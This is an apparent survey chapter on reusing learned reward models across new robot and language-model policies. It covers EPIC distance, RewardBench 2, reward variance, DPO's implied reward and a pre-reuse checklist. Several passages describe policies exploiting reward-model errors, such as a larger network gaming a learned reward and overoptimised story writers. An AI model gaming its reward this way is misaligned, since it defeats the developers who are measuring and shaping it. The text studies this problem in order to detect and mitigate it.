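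Someone who tested only the gentler learner would have seen success improve and might have approved the reward. In the recorded runs from that part of the study, Robometer scored a random success above a random failure 81% of the time, but only 37% of the time when the failure involved the wrong drawer.

This is good evidence that a reward can suit one way of training and not another. It doesn't directly test what happens when a reward model is used with a different policy from the one that generated its training data, because nobody had trained Robometer alongside these policies. Nobody seems to have published an experiment in 2025 or 2026 that learns a reward from human comparisons using one algorithm and then retrains on that reward using several others.

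### Scoring a policy's own mistakes in advance

Luo and colleagues turned their explanation into a check that needs no training. They sorted runs of the starting policy into successes, wrong-object failures and other failures, then scored them all with the reward model. If wrong-object failures score higher on average than the runs they could replace, training will probably make them more common. The check was correct in all nine studies where they tried it, and they made seven of those predictions before training. It took 120 to 512 runs, compared with 5,040 for training the policy once.

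However, somebody has to think of the category first, and the policy has to make the mistake at least occasionally before training. The check can't detect behaviour that first appears during training. It also applies to only one starting policy, so a learner that behaves differently needs a new check.

### Finding out what the reward responds to

Another approach is to examine the reward model itself. Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020), in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, did this in a gridworld where an agent earns 1 for covering a goal block and 0 otherwise. They fitted a network directly to the true reward, which should be easier than learning from human answers. They computed a *saliency map*, which shows how much a slight change to each pixel would change the network's output.

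The network should have used the picture before a move to find the goal and the picture after the move to find the agent, but the map showed that it mostly used the second picture. The researchers guessed that it had learned to output 0 if a goal block was visible anywhere and 1 if not. This shortcut works in the original environment because the agent hides the goal by standing on it. They tested the guess with pictures made by hand. When they removed the goal, the network output about 1, although the agent had achieved nothing. When they included two goals, it output about 0 even if the agent had just reached one of them.

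In the video game Seaquest, the most important region for the learned reward was the score display. (Ibarz and colleagues had covered up the score in their experiments to prevent this.)

It is easier to learn from inspection what a reward model responds to than whether that will cause bad behaviour. In an environment with two goals, the gridworld network's rewards were badly wrong, but new agents trained on them did almost as well as agents trained on the true reward. Reaching a goal still earned about 0, slightly more than anything else. Michaud and colleagues point out that the same network would fail completely if the environment contained an object that deletes all the goals, since the agent would head straight for it. Inspection revealed this flaw, which retraining in the two-goal environment would not have done.

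### Measuring the distance between two rewards

If the true reward is known, researchers can compare the learned reward with it directly. Subtracting one from the other doesn't work well, because potential-based shaping can change every reward value without changing which behavior is optimal. EPIC, a distance that Gleave and others introduced in 2021, removes the effects of shaping and scale before comparing the rewards.

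In this example, an agent can stay where it is or move between two positions, X and Y, and the discount factor is γ = 0.5. The shaping in the table comes from a potential of 0 at X and 2 at Y.

| Move | True reward | True reward with shaping | Reward for any change of position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay at X | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| X to Y | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Y to X | 0 | −2 | 1 |
| Stay at Y | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Let m(s) be the average reward for a move that starts at s and ends at a random position, and let m̄ be the average of m over all positions. EPIC replaces each reward with

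C(s, s′) = R(s, s′) + γm(s′) − m(s) − γm̄

For the move from X to Y, the true reward becomes 1 + 0.25 − 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.5, and the shaped one becomes 2 − 0.5 − 1 − 0 = 0.5. The other moves also agree, so both columns become −0.5, 0.5, −0.5, 0.5. The distance is √((1 − ρ)/2), where ρ is the correlation between the adjusted columns. For the true and shaped rewards, ρ is 1, so the distance is 0, as it should be. The last column becomes −0.5, 0.5, 0.5, −0.5, which has no correlation with the adjusted true reward, so its distance is √0.5, about 0.71. Exactly opposite rewards have a distance of 1.

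The random end positions cause problems in larger environments. On the bicycle track, they include an impossible jump from position 1 to position 4, and a learned reward may give that jump any number. In 2022, Wulfe and colleagues proposed a successor that uses a model of the environment to avoid relying on impossible moves.

Both distances need the true reward, so they are mainly useful for benchmarks, as Michaud and colleagues note. Averaging over moves can also hide a serious mistake. Suppose a learner truly earns 10 each time it arrives at any of 200 squares and 0 at any of another 200. The learned reward is correct except that it gives 12 for one of the worthless squares. If every square counts equally, the EPIC distance is only 0.06, but a learner trained on this reward that finds the square will stay there and earn no true reward.

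In McKinney and colleagues' 10 × 10 gridworld, the distance between the learned reward and the true reward started to grow after 400,000 steps of sampler training, but relearners did no worse.

The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient checks whether a reward ranks recorded runs as an expert does, and needs only the expert's preferences. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) uses it to compare learned rewards with known ones. The paper deliberately avoids training policies, partly to save computation and partly because the coefficient covers how a reward ranks all the runs, while a trained policy shows only which behaviour ranked highest. That broader coverage is an advantage for describing a task, but training pushes learners towards the top of the ranking, so mistakes there do the most harm.

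### Does a learned reward have to be reusable?

McKinney and colleagues argue that a method doesn't really learn a reward function if its rewards can't be used to retrain a policy. At most, they say, it learns a policy from preferences, with the reward model as an aid. They accept that this may be fine for someone who needs only a passable policy in the original environment and can discard the reward.

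Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, suggest treating that modest role as the normal one. They call two rewards *hackable* if there is any pair of policies that the rewards put in opposite orders. Their example is a robot that should clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1. Suppose the learned reward leaves out the kitchen. As long as the robot definitely cleans or doesn't clean each room, the two rewards never put two policies in opposite orders. But compare two policies that act partly at random:

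| Policy | Learned reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| Clean the attic 60% of the time | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Clean the attic 50% of the time and the kitchen always | 0.5 | 1.5 |

The learned reward gives a higher score to the policy that is worse by the true reward. Skalse and colleagues call such a pair of rewards hackable. They proved that, when all stochastic policies are allowed, two rewards avoid this only if they rank every policy identically or if one of them scores all policies equally. They conclude that learned rewards are almost certainly hackable and "cannot be safely optimized". They advise using such a reward to learn a policy in a controlled setting, then validating the policy before deployment.

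The theorem is correct, but the advice goes further than the theorem supports. A robot that fully optimises the learned reward still cleans the attic and the bedroom, so it scores at least 2 out of 3 on the true reward. Skalse and colleagues describe their own definition as arguably too strict, and note that a hackable reward won't necessarily lead to hacking. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) offers a more practical standard, under which hacking occurs when a policy optimised for an imperfect reward does worse on the true reward than some base policy. A base policy that cleans each room half the time scores 1.5, so the robot, which scores at least 2, isn't hacking by this standard.

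A weakness of McKinney and colleagues' standard is that a correct reward can fail a retraining test. The forgetful bird rewarded only for eating worms ate almost none, although the reward described the designer's goal exactly. So if one new learner fails, we know only that the reward and that learner don't work together, and we need more tests to find out which is at fault.

The two positions disagree more about terminology than about practice. If only the sampler's policy will be used, that policy needs testing, and a relearner's failure does no harm. Anyone who wants to publish the reward model, change the algorithm or train a larger network later needs evidence about new learners, because the sampler's good behavior doesn't show how they will perform.

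### A retraining test for other learners

A team that plans to reuse a reward could test it like this:

1. Freeze the reward model, including any constants that rescale its output.
2. Choose several learners: the sampler's algorithm with new random seeds, a larger network, and a different algorithm. Fix their settings and training time in advance.
3. Train at least five seeds of each from scratch. Also start the different algorithm from the sampler's final policy.
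4. Mix clips from all the final policies and ask people who don't know which is which whether each clip shows the task done properly. Keep these answers out of the reward model.
5. Compare their judgements with the return that the reward model predicts.

Here are invented results for the robot that carries coffee past a laptop, with 20 clips per seed:

| Learner | Predicted return | Judged successful | Worst seed |
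|---|---|---|---|
| Sampler | 50 | 90% | – |
| Same algorithm, new seeds | 49 | 86% | 80% |
| Same algorithm, larger network | 58 | 64% | 5% |
| Different algorithm, from scratch | 22 | 30% | 20% |
| Different algorithm, from the sampler's policy | 51 | 88% | 80% |

The larger network earned more predicted reward than the sampler but did the task worse, so it is probably exploiting an error in the learned reward. Suppose its five seeds succeeded 80%, 80%, 80%, 75% and 5% of the time. The average is 64%, but four seeds did better than that and one almost always failed. Treating the 100 clips as independent would give a standard error of about 5 percentage points, but calculating it from the variation between seeds gives about 15. The team should watch the worst seed's clips first.

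*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) reports an experiment with a frozen reward model in which the learner in one seed exploited the model's errors and its true performance collapsed, while the average hardly changed. If one seed in five fails this way, a test with three seeds has a 51% chance of missing the failure, and a test with five has a 33% chance.

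The different algorithm earned little predicted reward when trained from scratch, so its problem was failing to learn, not exploiting the reward. It did well when it started from the sampler's policy. Either the reward gives untrained policies too little direction or the algorithm explores poorly. To find out which, the team could train the same algorithm from scratch on a similar task with a known reward. If it succeeds there, the reward model is the more likely cause, and more comparisons of clumsy behaviour may help.

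The test uses 20 clips from each of 20 relearners. Labeling them at 30 seconds per clip would take people a little over three hours. The computing for 20 training runs will often cost more than the labels, so it makes sense to do the cheaper checks first.

A team that keeps repairing the reward until all these learners pass may overfit it to them. Muslimani and colleagues see this danger in judging rewards by the policies they train. To get a fairer idea of how the reward will work with an untried learner, the team can keep one algorithm out of every round of repairs and use it only once, at the end.

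## Moving reward models between language models

Developers who want to refine a language model can download a finished reward model instead of fitting one to new comparisons. Benchmarks rank these reward models by how often they pick the better answer. Whether the top-ranked model is a good choice depends on how the developer will use its scores and, for training, on which language model will learn from them.

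### Training on scores or just picking the best answer

When a reward model trains a language model, the language model is the policy and a whole answer counts as one action. Training repeats four steps:

1. The policy writes several answers to a prompt.
2. The reward model gives each answer a score.
3. The algorithm makes answers with above-average scores more likely and answers with below-average scores less likely.
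4. A penalty pulls the policy back towards the model it started from.

Together, these steps try to maximise

E[r(x, y)] − λ · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here x is the prompt, y the answer, r the score, and π_ref the starting model, usually called the *reference model*. KL is the average of log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) over the policy's own answers, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. With λ = 0.05, an answer that is 100 times as likely under the policy as under the reference model loses 0.05 × log 100, or about 0.23 points.

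*Best-of-N sampling* uses the same scores without training the model. The model writes N answers and the user gets the one with the highest score, so only the order of the scores matters. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows that a reward model that ranks every pair correctly is always optimal for best-of-N sampling. It may not be optimal for training, because the size of the gaps between scores also matters there and the model keeps changing in response to whatever earns a high score.

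### Seventeen reward models and one policy

In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) tested both uses. Their benchmark has 1,865 prompts in six areas, including factual accuracy, mathematics and safety. Most prompts come with one good answer and three worse ones, so random guessing gives a score of 25%.

In a best-of-N sampling experiment, the 8-billion-parameter model Tulu 3 8B SFT wrote 16 answers to each question in a set of standard tests, and each of 113 reward models selected the answer it scored highest. The correlation between a reward model's benchmark score and the quality of its selections was 0.87.

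The researchers then used 17 reward models to train the same Tulu model with PPO. Before this training, the model averaged 54.1 on nine tests. The two right-hand columns in the table below show averages over different sets of tests, so only figures within a column are comparable.

| Reward models | Number | Benchmark score | Best of 16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built on Tulu, with Tulu comparisons | 9 | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
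| The same, but with reversed preferences | 3 | 6.1–42.0 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 3 | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |
| Built on Tulu, with only other comparisons | 2 | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |

The three Llama-based reward models had the highest benchmark scores and made the best picks, but training with them barely improved the policy. Training with any of the nine in the top row gave about the same result, although their benchmark scores differed by almost 19 points. The benchmark did identify the three reward models that the researchers had spoiled on purpose. Across the other 14, the correlation between benchmark score and training result works out to about −0.7.

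One pair of reward models isolates the effect of the base model fairly well. Both learned from the same comparisons, with the same learning rate and a single pass through the data. The one based on Llama Instruct scored higher on the benchmark than the one based on Tulu (72.9 versus 67.9), but led to a lower score after PPO (54.5 versus 60.4). Tulu and Llama Instruct were both developed from the same pretrained Llama model, so the mismatch came entirely from their later training. Reward models built on a later version of Tulu worked as well as those built on the policy itself.

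It is less clear why the base model matters so much. Malik and colleagues scored answers from eight language models to 977 prompts and found that reward models tend to rank the output of their own base model higher than other reward models do. This preference might pull a Tulu policy towards Llama's habits, but it was slight. The researchers also didn't train a Llama policy with the Llama-based reward models, so the mismatch may not be the cause. Those reward models may train any policy badly.

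The reward models in the bottom row had a different problem. They were trained only on the Skywork collection, while PPO used prompts from the Tulu collection. Their best-of-16 results were also worse than those of eight of the nine reward models in the top row, so the benchmark overrated them for both PPO and best-of-16.

Malik and colleagues advise developers to copy a leading reward model's training recipe rather than reuse the trained model itself. For a new policy, developers would start from a model in the policy's own family and train it on the same kind of comparisons.

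### Accurate scores that are too close together

A reward model can rank every answer correctly and still give nearly equal scores to everything a particular policy is likely to write. Training then has little to work with. Razin and colleagues measure this with the *reward variance*, the average squared distance between the scores and their mean:

Var = E[(r(x, y) − r̄(x))²], with y drawn from the policy

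The policy appears in the definition because it determines which answers count. Here are two invented sets of scores for four answers to one prompt:

| Answer | Reward model K | Reward model L |
|---|---|---|
| A (worst) | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| C | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| D (best) | 1 | 1 |

K and L both rank the answers perfectly and use the same range. Suppose a weak policy writes A and B equally often, while a strong policy writes C and D equally often. For the weak policy, the reward variance is 0.4² = 0.16 under K and 0.05² = 0.0025 under L. For the strong policy, these two values are swapped. K is therefore better for the weak policy and L for the strong one, although both would get a perfect score on a benchmark that counts correct rankings.

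With the simplest kind of policy update and no penalty, the weak policy takes eight times as long to reach a given share of B answers under L, because the gap between A and B is an eighth as large. Razin and colleagues prove more generally that the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount grows at least in proportion to Var^(−1/3). In the example, the variance is 64 times smaller under L, so this minimum time is four times as long. They also prove that training can be arbitrarily slow with a perfectly accurate reward model where it is fast with an almost completely inaccurate one, and that two policies can need different reward models. The last two proofs assume a simplified policy with a separate adjustable number for every possible answer.

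Multiplying L's scores by eight would help the weak policy, but it would make the strong policy's updates eight times larger. GRPO divides by the spread of scores within each group of answers, so in this example it would scale both gaps to the same size. But this division also magnifies errors in the scores. If each score is off by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.1, a gap of 0.1 will be reversed about 24% of the time, while a gap of 0.8 almost never will. Razin and colleagues report that their conclusions also held with GRPO.

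Their main experiment trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model, using a strong public reward model as a stand-in for the true reward. Training on a reward that ranked every answer correctly but gave them scores that were close together raised the true reward much more slowly than training on less accurate rewards. For the first couple of passes through the prompts, training on some of the imperfect reward models even worked better than training on the true reward. In longer runs, their benefit levelled off sooner, and the true reward could start to fall.

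Variance alone is not enough to identify the best reward model for training either. In a further experiment with four public reward models and several policies, the least accurate reward model had the highest variance for every policy. Training with it raised its own scores the most, but another reward model raised the true reward more, and which one raised it most depended on the policy.

Variance also falls as a policy improves and its answers become more alike. *LLM-as-a-Tutor* (2026) describes scoring rubrics that change along with the policy so that its answers continue to get different scores. The final version of such a rubric may be a poor choice for a policy that is just starting to learn, much as the reward models in the HalfCheetah experiments gave new learners too little help to get started.

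### What fresh comparisons do for the current policy

Developers can raise both variance and accuracy for a given policy by asking about answers that the policy wrote itself, known as *on-policy* data. Razin and colleagues fitted five reward models to different mixtures of these answers and answers from other models in a public dataset:

| Share of prompts with the policy's own answers | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on the dataset's answers |
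|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |

Fresh comparisons help because they cover the mistakes this policy makes and the pairs of its answers that are hard to rank. A reward model trained only on other models' answers may never have been trained to tell apart two typical answers from this policy.

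The reward model in the top row suited the policy best but was the least accurate on answers from elsewhere, by 10 percentage points or more. In the second row, replacing a quarter of the policy's own answers lowered accuracy by 0.4 points on that policy and raised it by about 10 points on other models' answers. A team that expects to change policies could replace a similar share in every round of labelling. The proportion may differ in other settings, since these figures come from one small policy and a reward model that supplied all the labels. With human labellers, comparisons from different rounds may also reflect different beliefs about what the model can do.

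### Direct preference optimisation and its implied reward

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model, which seems to remove the question of reuse. It starts from the same formula as the wrong-drawer calculation for the robot. After ideal training with a penalty of strength β, the policy π\* gives each answer a probability of π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x), where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

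r(x, y) = β log[π\*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x)

Two answers to the same prompt have the same Z(x), so it cancels when a labeler compares them. DPO puts the rest into the Bradley–Terry formula and adjusts the policy to fit people's choices:

loss = −log σ(β log[π(y⁺|x)/π_ref(y⁺|x)] − β log[π(y⁻|x)/π_ref(y⁻|x)])

Here y⁺ is the preferred answer, y⁻ the rejected one, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). Suppose training has doubled the probability of the preferred answer and halved that of the rejected one. With β = 0.1, their implied rewards differ by 0.1 × (0.69 + 0.69), or about 0.14, so the formula gives this preference a probability of 53%.

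Anyone who has both the trained model and the reference model can compute the implied reward of a new answer. *Reward Auditor* (Zang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) therefore lists DPO models as one family of reward models. But the reward depends on both models, so publishing only the trained model does not publish the reward. If the trained model gives an answer a probability of 0.02 and the reference model gives it 0.01, the implied reward is positive. With a different reference model that gives the answer 0.04, the implied reward is negative. Training the model further also changes the reward.

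*Rethinking Relative Policy Differences Transfer of On-Policy Distillation* (2026) examines methods that use the difference between an expert and its reference model to train a third model, the target. With an 8-billion-parameter target, the more the expert had improved on its reference, the more the target gained (a correlation of 0.96). Differences that came from training on the task transferred well, but those between two independently trained models of different sizes did not necessarily transfer, since such models may differ in many ways unrelated to the task.

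It is usually simpler to keep the comparisons and run DPO again on the new policy. The Tulu model its developers trained with DPO averaged 60.3 on Malik and colleagues' tests, about the same as the policies trained with PPO and a well-matched reward model. But the comparisons still have to suit the new policy.

### When more training makes the answers worse

*Overoptimisation* happens when further training keeps raising the reward model's scores while the real quality of the answers falls. Early in training, the policy can usually raise its score most easily by writing better answers. Later, it has made most of the improvements that the reward model can detect, and the remaining gains in score come from the reward model's errors.

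Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, followed this process in creative writing. Their reward models were language models that picked the better of two stories. They trained a 32-billion-parameter judge on Reddit votes and used it as the standard of quality. They then trained smaller judges to imitate it and used those judges to train policies by online DPO, in which the current policy writes new pairs of stories throughout training.

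In one run, a 4-billion-parameter judge that wrote out its reasoning before each verdict trained a policy of the same size. The large judge's Elo rating of the policy peaked at 803 and fell to 501 by step 460. On the usual Elo scale, this drop means the large judge would prefer the peak version's stories to the step-460 version's about 85% of the time.

The researchers also trained policies of different sizes with the same small reasoning judge. The two smallest policies were still close to their best when training ended at about step 460. The 4-billion-parameter policy peaked around step 320, and the 8-billion-parameter one around step 130. The larger policy may have found the judge's weaknesses sooner. A developer who reused the judge with a larger policy and kept the same number of steps would have trained well past the policy's peak.

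Larger policies kept doing better when the judge answered without writing out its reasoning. Policies trained with this kind of judge peaked higher than those trained with reasoning judges in seven of eight matched comparisons, even though the reasoning judges agreed with the large judge more often on a fixed set of stories. In the eighth comparison, which used the smallest policy, the results were too close to separate the two kinds. In another experiment, a partly trained reasoning judge with 79.2% accuracy trained a better policy than a later version of the same judge with 82.3% accuracy.

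These results may not hold for human readers. The large judge also answered without reasoning and came from the same model family as the judges that did well, so it may have shared their preferences. When a different model compared stories from the two kinds of training, it chose those from the non-reasoning judges in only 42 of 80 cases. At the peak of one highly rated run, 94% of the stories had the same opening line, so the large judge had apparently become a target of overoptimisation too.

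The standard remedy for a policy exploiting its reward model is a stronger penalty for drifting from the reference model, but this can do more harm than good. Raychev and colleagues tried five values of β, which sets the penalty's strength, with a non-reasoning judge. Performance peaked at about 1,120 points with the weakest penalty and at less than 400 with the strongest, which hardly let the policy change. The right strength depends on how quickly a particular policy starts to exploit a particular reward model.

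Raychev and colleagues used only one training algorithm, so they couldn't test whether the choice of algorithm matters as much as the training method did in the robot experiments with Robometer.

### Can one reward model serve several policies?

*Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (Dou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence that a reward model can be moved between language models. It introduces POLAR, a reward model that scores an answer by comparing it with a reference answer to the same prompt. POLAR first learns from a large set of machine-written answers to recognise whether two came from the same language model, then learns from human rankings which differences people care about.

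They trained four policies with PPO, using two sizes of POLAR and five ordinary reward models. The table shows averages over 20 tests for three of the seven:

| Policy | Before training | InternLM2-Reward-7B | WorldPM-72B | POLAR-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM3 8B | 56.5 | 57.8 | 60.5 | 63.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 47.4 | 48.1 | 49.6 | 56.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 55.0 | 55.0 | 58.8 | 60.9 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 64.5 | 64.3 | 67.2 | 70.5 |

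POLAR-7B improved every policy by about 6 to 9 points. The ordinary reward models also did better than the theory might suggest, raising the average score in 18 of 20 combinations of reward model and policy. Razin and colleagues proved that the best reward model can depend on the policy, but here the same four of the seven reward models took the top four places, in the same order, for every policy.

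Some scores fell in ways the averages don't show. InternLM2-Reward-7B raised the InternLM policy's coding score by 4 points but lowered Llama's by 11 and the smaller Qwen model's by 6. This fits the finding that a reward model works best within its own model family. But POLAR is also based on an InternLM model, and Llama gained the most from it.

POLAR needs a reference answer for every training prompt, written by a person or a stronger model. The reference makes judging easier because the reward model can compare an answer with a good one instead of judging it in isolation. An ordinary 7-billion-parameter reward model fitted to the same human rankings raised the InternLM policy's score from 56.5 to 59.7. Adding reference answers raised it to 60.8, and adding the initial training on machine-written answers raised it to 63.2. Training the policy to imitate the reference answers directly produced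 no improvement, so the gain didn't come from the references alone.

Wang, Lee and colleagues (2025) ran the opposite comparison at NVIDIA for *Nemotron-Cascade*, using reward models of four sizes to train the same 7-billion-parameter policy. Scores on the original RewardBench rose with size, from 92.0 for the smallest reward model to 95.2 for the largest, which had 72 billion parameters. The largest also gave the best results on a test of general helpfulness that corrects for style. The smallest tended to reward length, so the policy learned to write longer answers.

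In this comparison, the reward model with the highest benchmark score also produced the best policy. Wang and colleagues warn that this isn't always so, although low-scoring reward models usually produce poor policies. They suspect that differences between scores above 90 matter less than whether a policy can exploit the reward model, for example by writing longer responses.

They also found that training settings don't carry over between reward models. A drift penalty, a different way of averaging the loss and a limit on extreme rewards extended stable training from 350 to 950 steps with the smallest reward model. Training with the largest was already stable without these measures and worked about as well. Prompts unlike those the reward model had learned from often made training unstable or caused it to collapse, so the team used only prompts from the reward model's own dataset.

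These findings conflict less than they seem to. Even Malik and colleagues' Llama-based reward models improved the Tulu policy slightly, from 54.1 to between 54.5 and 56.4, though a matched reward model would have added six points. Dou and colleagues didn't build a matched reward model for each of their policies, so their results don't show how much more a matched one would have helped. A strong reward model from outside the policy's model family will probably help, but a developer who can train a new one from within that family may get considerably more improvement.

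### Checks before reusing a reward model

The cheap checks come first, since a reward model that fails them may not be worth a training run:

1. **Compare origins.** Find out which base model the reward model grew out of, which prompts it learned from and which models wrote the answers. If the base model comes from another family but the comparisons are available, fit a new reward model to them. For a DPO model, make sure that the exact reference model is available too.
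2. **Look at the spread of scores.** Have the new policy write about eight answers to each of a few hundred training prompts. Put candidate reward models on the same scale, then compare how far apart they place the answers to each prompt. Prompts whose answers all score about the same will contribute little.
3. **Measure accuracy on the new policy's answers.** Ask people to compare 200 pairs of these answers and count how often the reward model agrees. At 65% agreement, the standard error is about 3 points, so this separates a good reward model from a bad one but not two similar ones. Check whether its mistakes favour longer answers.
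4. **Change things that shouldn't matter.** Zang and colleagues measure how much a reward model's confidence in the preferred answer drops after ten kinds of change, such as typos and different formatting. They count a weakness only if the drop is statistically significant and larger than a limit that the user sets.
5. **Do a short training run.** Save the policy at regular intervals and have people compare its answers with those of the starting model, without knowing which is which. Choose the stopping point by their judgements, and choose it again for every new policy. Look at many answers together, because a shared opening line is invisible to someone who reads one story at a time.

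If the reward model fails the accuracy check, the most direct fix is to train it on comparisons of the new policy's answers. Including some of the original comparisons should help it stay usable for the next policy.
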